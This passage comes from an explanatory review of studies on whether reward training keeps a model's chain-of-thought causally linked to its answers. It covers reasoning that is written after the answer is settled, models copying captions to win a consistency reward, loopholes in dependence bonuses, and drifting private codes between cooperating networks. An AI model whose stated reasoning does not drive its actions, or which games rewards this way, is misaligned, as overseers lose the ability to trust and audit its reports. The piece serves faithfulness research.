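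Zhao and colleagues also tested five existing models that other groups had trained from the same starting model using reinforcement learning. They began each model's reasoning with a false statement, such as one naming the wrong object as the closer of two, and let the model continue. Some models still answered correctly, often after reasoning that supported the wrong answer. The models that best resisted the false statements were also the ones whose answers were least consistent with their reasoning. The same tradeoff appears in driving, where a planner that ignores its text is unaffected by errors in it.

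Suppressing the reasoning altogether made little difference to the accuracy of these five models. Across five benchmarks, accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. It never fell by more than 2.25 points. Most of these questions resemble the example in which a model can earn 95% of the reward from the input alone. When a model can get the answer from the picture, a correct explanation adds almost nothing to its reward.

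### Better texts that matter less

Consistency can't measure how strongly the text influences an answer that agrees with it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this influence directly in *Of Chains and Gains* by swapping texts before and after reward training. Their models look at a picture, write about its quality, then give it a score. The reward depends only on how well the scores match human ratings, either for each picture or in how they rank pairs of pictures.

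For the swap, they kept the picture and replaced the model's text with text it had written about another picture, chosen at random. They compared the new scores with the human ratings of both pictures. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The pictures come from KADID-10k, a set of photographs with artificial distortions, and the trained models had learned from other pictures in that set.

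| Model | Own text, rating of the picture shown | Swapped text, rating of the picture shown | Swapped text, rating of the other picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.598 |
| The same, after reward for scores | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 |
| The same, after reward for ranking | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.108 |
| 32 billion parameters, before training | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.584 |
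| The same, after reward for scores | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.667 |

Before training, both models based their scores for a picture almost entirely on the text. After training, the smaller model relied mostly on the picture. The larger one still relied more on the text than on the picture, but by a much smaller margin.

Training on scores improved the texts themselves. When Li and colleagues gave the untrained small model the texts written by its trained version, its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.601 to 0.876. But the trained model depended on these texts much less than the untrained one did, reaching 0.879 with the untrained model's texts and 0.893 with its own. The larger model depended more on good text, and its correlation fell from 0.819 to 0.659 when it used the texts from before training.

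Both terms of the gradient seem to have had an effect. At the start, the scores depended on the text, so better texts earned more reward and the first term improved them. Meanwhile, the second term trained the model to judge the picture directly, and as the model got better at this, the scores depended less on the text. By the usual signs, the reasoning had improved, since it was more informative and came with more accurate scores.

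Replacing the words with meaningless filler changed the correlation by at most 0.05 in any of these models, before or after training. Like Alpamayo 1.5 on real roads, the models did not need the content of the text and followed it mainly when it contradicted the picture. The reward reduced the text's power to override the picture. This makes a model safer against bad text, but a user who corrects the description also has less effect on the score.

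An outcome reward strengthens a model's reliance on any cue that predicts success, whether or not the text mentions it, so the direct route from input to score can also come to depend on cues that nobody would accept as reasons. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added a neutral sentence to the prompt, repeated eight times for most of the good pictures and written once for most of the bad ones. A model trained this way reached a correlation of 0.891 when the test kept the pattern and 0.594 when the test reversed it. A model trained with the repetitions assigned at random stayed at about 0.82 in both cases. Even an arbitrary letter, A or B, had a small effect.

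Li and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues (2026), among others, for the finding that outcome rewards can raise accuracy without making the reasoning causally important. On this task, Li and colleagues found that the causal importance of the text even fell.

### Agents that act as well without writing

Scoring pictures may be an unusually visual task, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, found a similar pattern in agents that carry out household tasks, science experiments and software commands through text. At various points during training, they compared the action an agent chose after writing its reasoning with the action it chose when made to answer immediately.

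During training, the agent's actions improved both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped throughout, but its advantage didn't grow, and the agent increasingly chose the same action either way. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reasoning with text that supported a different action, agents from later in training were more likely to keep the action they would have chosen without reasoning.

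Most of these results come from supervised training on successful runs, although Liu and colleagues report similar trends under reinforcement learning. The two should behave alike because the gradient for supervised training on recorded texts and actions has the same two terms, with R set to 1 for every recorded example. Like reinforcement learning, supervised training teaches the agent to predict the action from everything it can see, much of which is the prompt.

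Liu and colleagues point to the length of the prompt, which contains the instructions and the history of the task so far. When the network chose an action, nearly 80% of its attention went to the prompt. On three sets of exam-style questions with short prompts, training did not bring answers with and without reasoning closer together. But two of those sets contain hard mathematics and science problems, which a model may be unable to solve without writing out steps, so prompt length isn't the only possible explanation.

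Their remedy drops the second term of the loss, which covers the action, for a random 30% of training examples. With GRPO, this raised the scores of two models on unfamiliar tasks in all three environments, by 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same change to supervised training, swapped reasoning no longer lost its influence as training went on. The advantage of acting after reasoning also grew in the household and science tasks, though less clearly for software commands. These results are the most direct evidence here that the training signal on the action weakens the link, because reducing that signal stopped the decline in the reasoning's influence.

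### Rewarding dependence on the text

If outcome rewards don't pay for dependence, a designer can try to add a payment for it. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, did this for an assistant that listens to a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, with the reward

r = 1[decision correct] · (1 + 0.3 · dep)

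The first factor is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The value of dep is 1 if the model's decision changes when its reasoning is cut short, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision therefore earns 1.3 if it depends on the complete reasoning and 1 if it doesn't.

Because there are only two possible decisions, the model can earn the bonus under this formula only if it would have decided wrongly from the shortened text. A model whose reasoning supports the correct decision from the first sentence therefore earns less than one whose reasoning first supports the wrong decision and corrects itself at the end.

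A model can also earn the bonus more easily, by speaking whenever its reasoning is incomplete and staying silent otherwise. Silence is the right choice about 87% of the time, so this rule would often earn the bonus whatever the reasoning said. Without any reasoning, the untrained model chose to speak at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and cutting its reasoning short pushed it back towards speaking. Mendi and Bent found that replacing the removed text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions than removing it alone did. Much of the bonus therefore depended on whether a complete stretch of reasoning was present, rather than on its content.

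The model did not measurably exploit this loophole during training. On macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives speaking and silence equal weight, it scored 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training with a reward for accuracy alone, and 0.549 with the bonus. These differences are smaller than those between repeated runs. The dependence that the bonus rewarded didn't increase either. One reason may be that GRPO gives no signal when all eight attempts lead to the same decision, including when the model is confidently wrong.

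The stated reasons became more accurate. The type of reason the model gave for speaking, such as correcting a factual error, matched the true type in 37.8% of cases before training and 47.4% after training with the bonus. Mendi and Bent warn against treating this as greater faithfulness, since a model can name the right reason without having acted on it.

A better bonus would compare the model's partial reasoning with filler of the same length. Mendi and Bent ran this comparison as a test but have not yet used it as a reward. They found that the content of the untrained model's reasoning had a modest but reliable influence. Even this bonus would measure only whether the content matters, so a model could earn it by stating its decision in the text and then copying it.

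### Rewarding consistency

Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding a correct answer only if a judge model found that the reasoning supported it. Used by itself, this reward kept the model's reasoning and answers consistent, so the drift they had seen between the two under outcome rewards is not inevitable.

They then combined the consistency reward with training data meant to make the model resist misleading text. In 40% of cases, the question came with an added caption or opening line of reasoning, which was false half the time. This data made the model better at ignoring false captions when training used an ordinary outcome reward. When they added the consistency reward, training became unstable and the model often fell back on copying the added text.

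One picture showed carrot sticks, but the caption called them celery sticks. A model trained only on the mixed data described the picture step by step and answered "carrot sticks". The model that was also trained with the consistency reward repeated the caption as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks".

Copying a true caption gives the model a correct answer and a matching explanation in one step, while describing the picture afresh risks a mistake in either. A model that could recognise false captions would still earn more reward, but Zhao and colleagues believe their starting model could not do this reliably. The copied text probably did control the answer, so the model was highly faithful by the standard of an editing test, even though it was wrong and what it wrote came from the caption instead of the picture.

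A judge that checks for consistency can't detect the opposite failure either. A model that picks "carrot sticks" immediately and then writes a matching description earns the full reward, even though the description didn't affect the answer.

### Methods that report gains

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards accuracy in individual reasoning steps. The model answers questions by combining facts from several documents, and the training data records which facts each question requires. A second model checks whether each reasoning step uses only those facts. Training then credits only the supported steps in attempts that did better than average and penalises only the unsupported steps in attempts that did worse.

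The reward for the final answer also discourages guessing. Suppose the model initially answers 60% of questions correctly and 16% wrongly, and declines the rest. A correct answer then earns 0.16, a wrong one earns −0.60, and declining a question it could have answered earns 0. Guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model's chance of being right exceeds 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.16) ≈ 79%.

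The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over three question sets, wrong answers fell to 9.8%, compared with 16.1% under GRPO, and correct answers rose from 80.7% to 84.3%. The gain in supported steps carried over to school maths problems the model hadn't trained on, as judged by a language model that compared each step with a reference solution.

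These improvements are useful, but they concern whether the text is true. Gui and colleagues call a step faithful if the evidence supports it, and they did not edit the steps to see whether the answer changed. Their method trains the text and the answer with separate signals. The text can therefore become accurate, and could even score 100% on their measure, even if the model takes its answer straight from the documents.

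In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) try to reduce the text a model writes after its answer is settled. They stop the model after each step and make it answer. Once it gives the correct answer, they count every later step as "theater". Doing this throughout training would be slow, so they train a small classifier (a probe) to recognise such steps from the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model. During reinforcement learning, an attempt with too much theater receives no reward, even if its answer is correct.

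The probe flagged 26.7% of the solutions to a set of programming problems after ordinary GRPO and 7.6% after the new method. Penalising length instead shortened the texts but raised the flagged share to 37.4%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. Because the probe also influenced the training, an independent check matters more. GPT-4.1, which didn't see the probe's scores, judged 49% of the solutions faithful with ordinary training and 73% with the new method. But in side-by-side comparisons on these problems, a judge picked the ordinary model as more padded in only 57% of pairs, not far above chance.

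Some of the other improvements are small in absolute terms. Theater fell by 100% on school maths problems, from three flagged solutions in 500 to none, and by half on exam questions, from eight in 500 to four. The effect on programming accuracy depends on the measure. The best score during training rose from 0.30 to 0.37, but the finished model solved 18.3% of the 131 test problems, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary model. That difference of four problems is too small to show real harm or support a claim of improvement.

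Parekh and Goyal state that their measure concerns timing, not whether the visible steps caused the answer. A model that knows its answer before writing, and adds one short sentence to justify it, would show no theater by this measure. The method can remove text that comes too late to matter, such as much of the second half of the reasoning in the grid-playing agent that Okcu and colleagues studied, but it can't stop the model from choosing its answer before it begins to write.

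Each of these rewards depends on something easier to measure than what an auditor wants to know, which is whether the stated reason determined the action. A model can therefore get a high reward even when it did not. Penalising a model for what it writes has a similar weakness, because the penalty can change the text without changing the behaviour.

### When the words change their meaning

Even if a reward made every action depend on the text, it would not determine what the words mean. Suppose one network writes "left" or "right" and another moves a robot arm accordingly. If both networks swap the meanings of the two words, the arm makes the same movements and earns the same reward. With eight messages, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign them to eight actions, and all earn the same outcome reward as long as the writer and actor use the same assignment.

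Training usually starts from ordinary language, and a complete swap of word meanings would cause confusion that lowers reward at first. Gradual changes are more likely, especially where they don't lower reward. Suppose that in one warehouse all the heavy boxes are red. The actor may learn to grip hard at the word "red", and the writer may then use "red" for anything heavy. This works until a supervisor types "pick up the red box" for a light carton and the arm crushes it. As with concept scores, the text can carry a private code, and training the writer and actor together creates an incentive to develop one.

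Reinforcement learning can cause semantic drift, in which agents come to use messages in ways that don't match their ordinary meanings. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) studied this in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, using pairs of agents. An instructor writes subgoals in natural language, and an executor carries them out. They proved that training on several tasks at once eliminates drift in a family of simple signalling games, and found that it reduced drift in a complex strategy game.

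The warehouse example shows why more tasks can help. If the same actor also works in a second warehouse, where red boxes are light and blue ones are heavy, it can no longer treat "red" as meaning "heavy" without dropping or crushing something. Each new task removes some of the coincidences that let a word change its meaning without hurting performance. But if the writer and actor had swapped "red" and "blue" everywhere, adding tasks would never reveal the swap, so it still matters that training begins with ordinary language and stays close to it.

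Freezing the actor, as Gkountouras and Titov did with the model that read their image descriptions, prevents it from learning new meanings. Freezing also removes the second term of the gradient, so the actor can't learn to bypass the text during training, and the reward can improve the text only through the meanings the actor already uses. This works only if the actor already depends on the text. If it ignores the text, the first term averages to zero, and the reward can't create that dependence.
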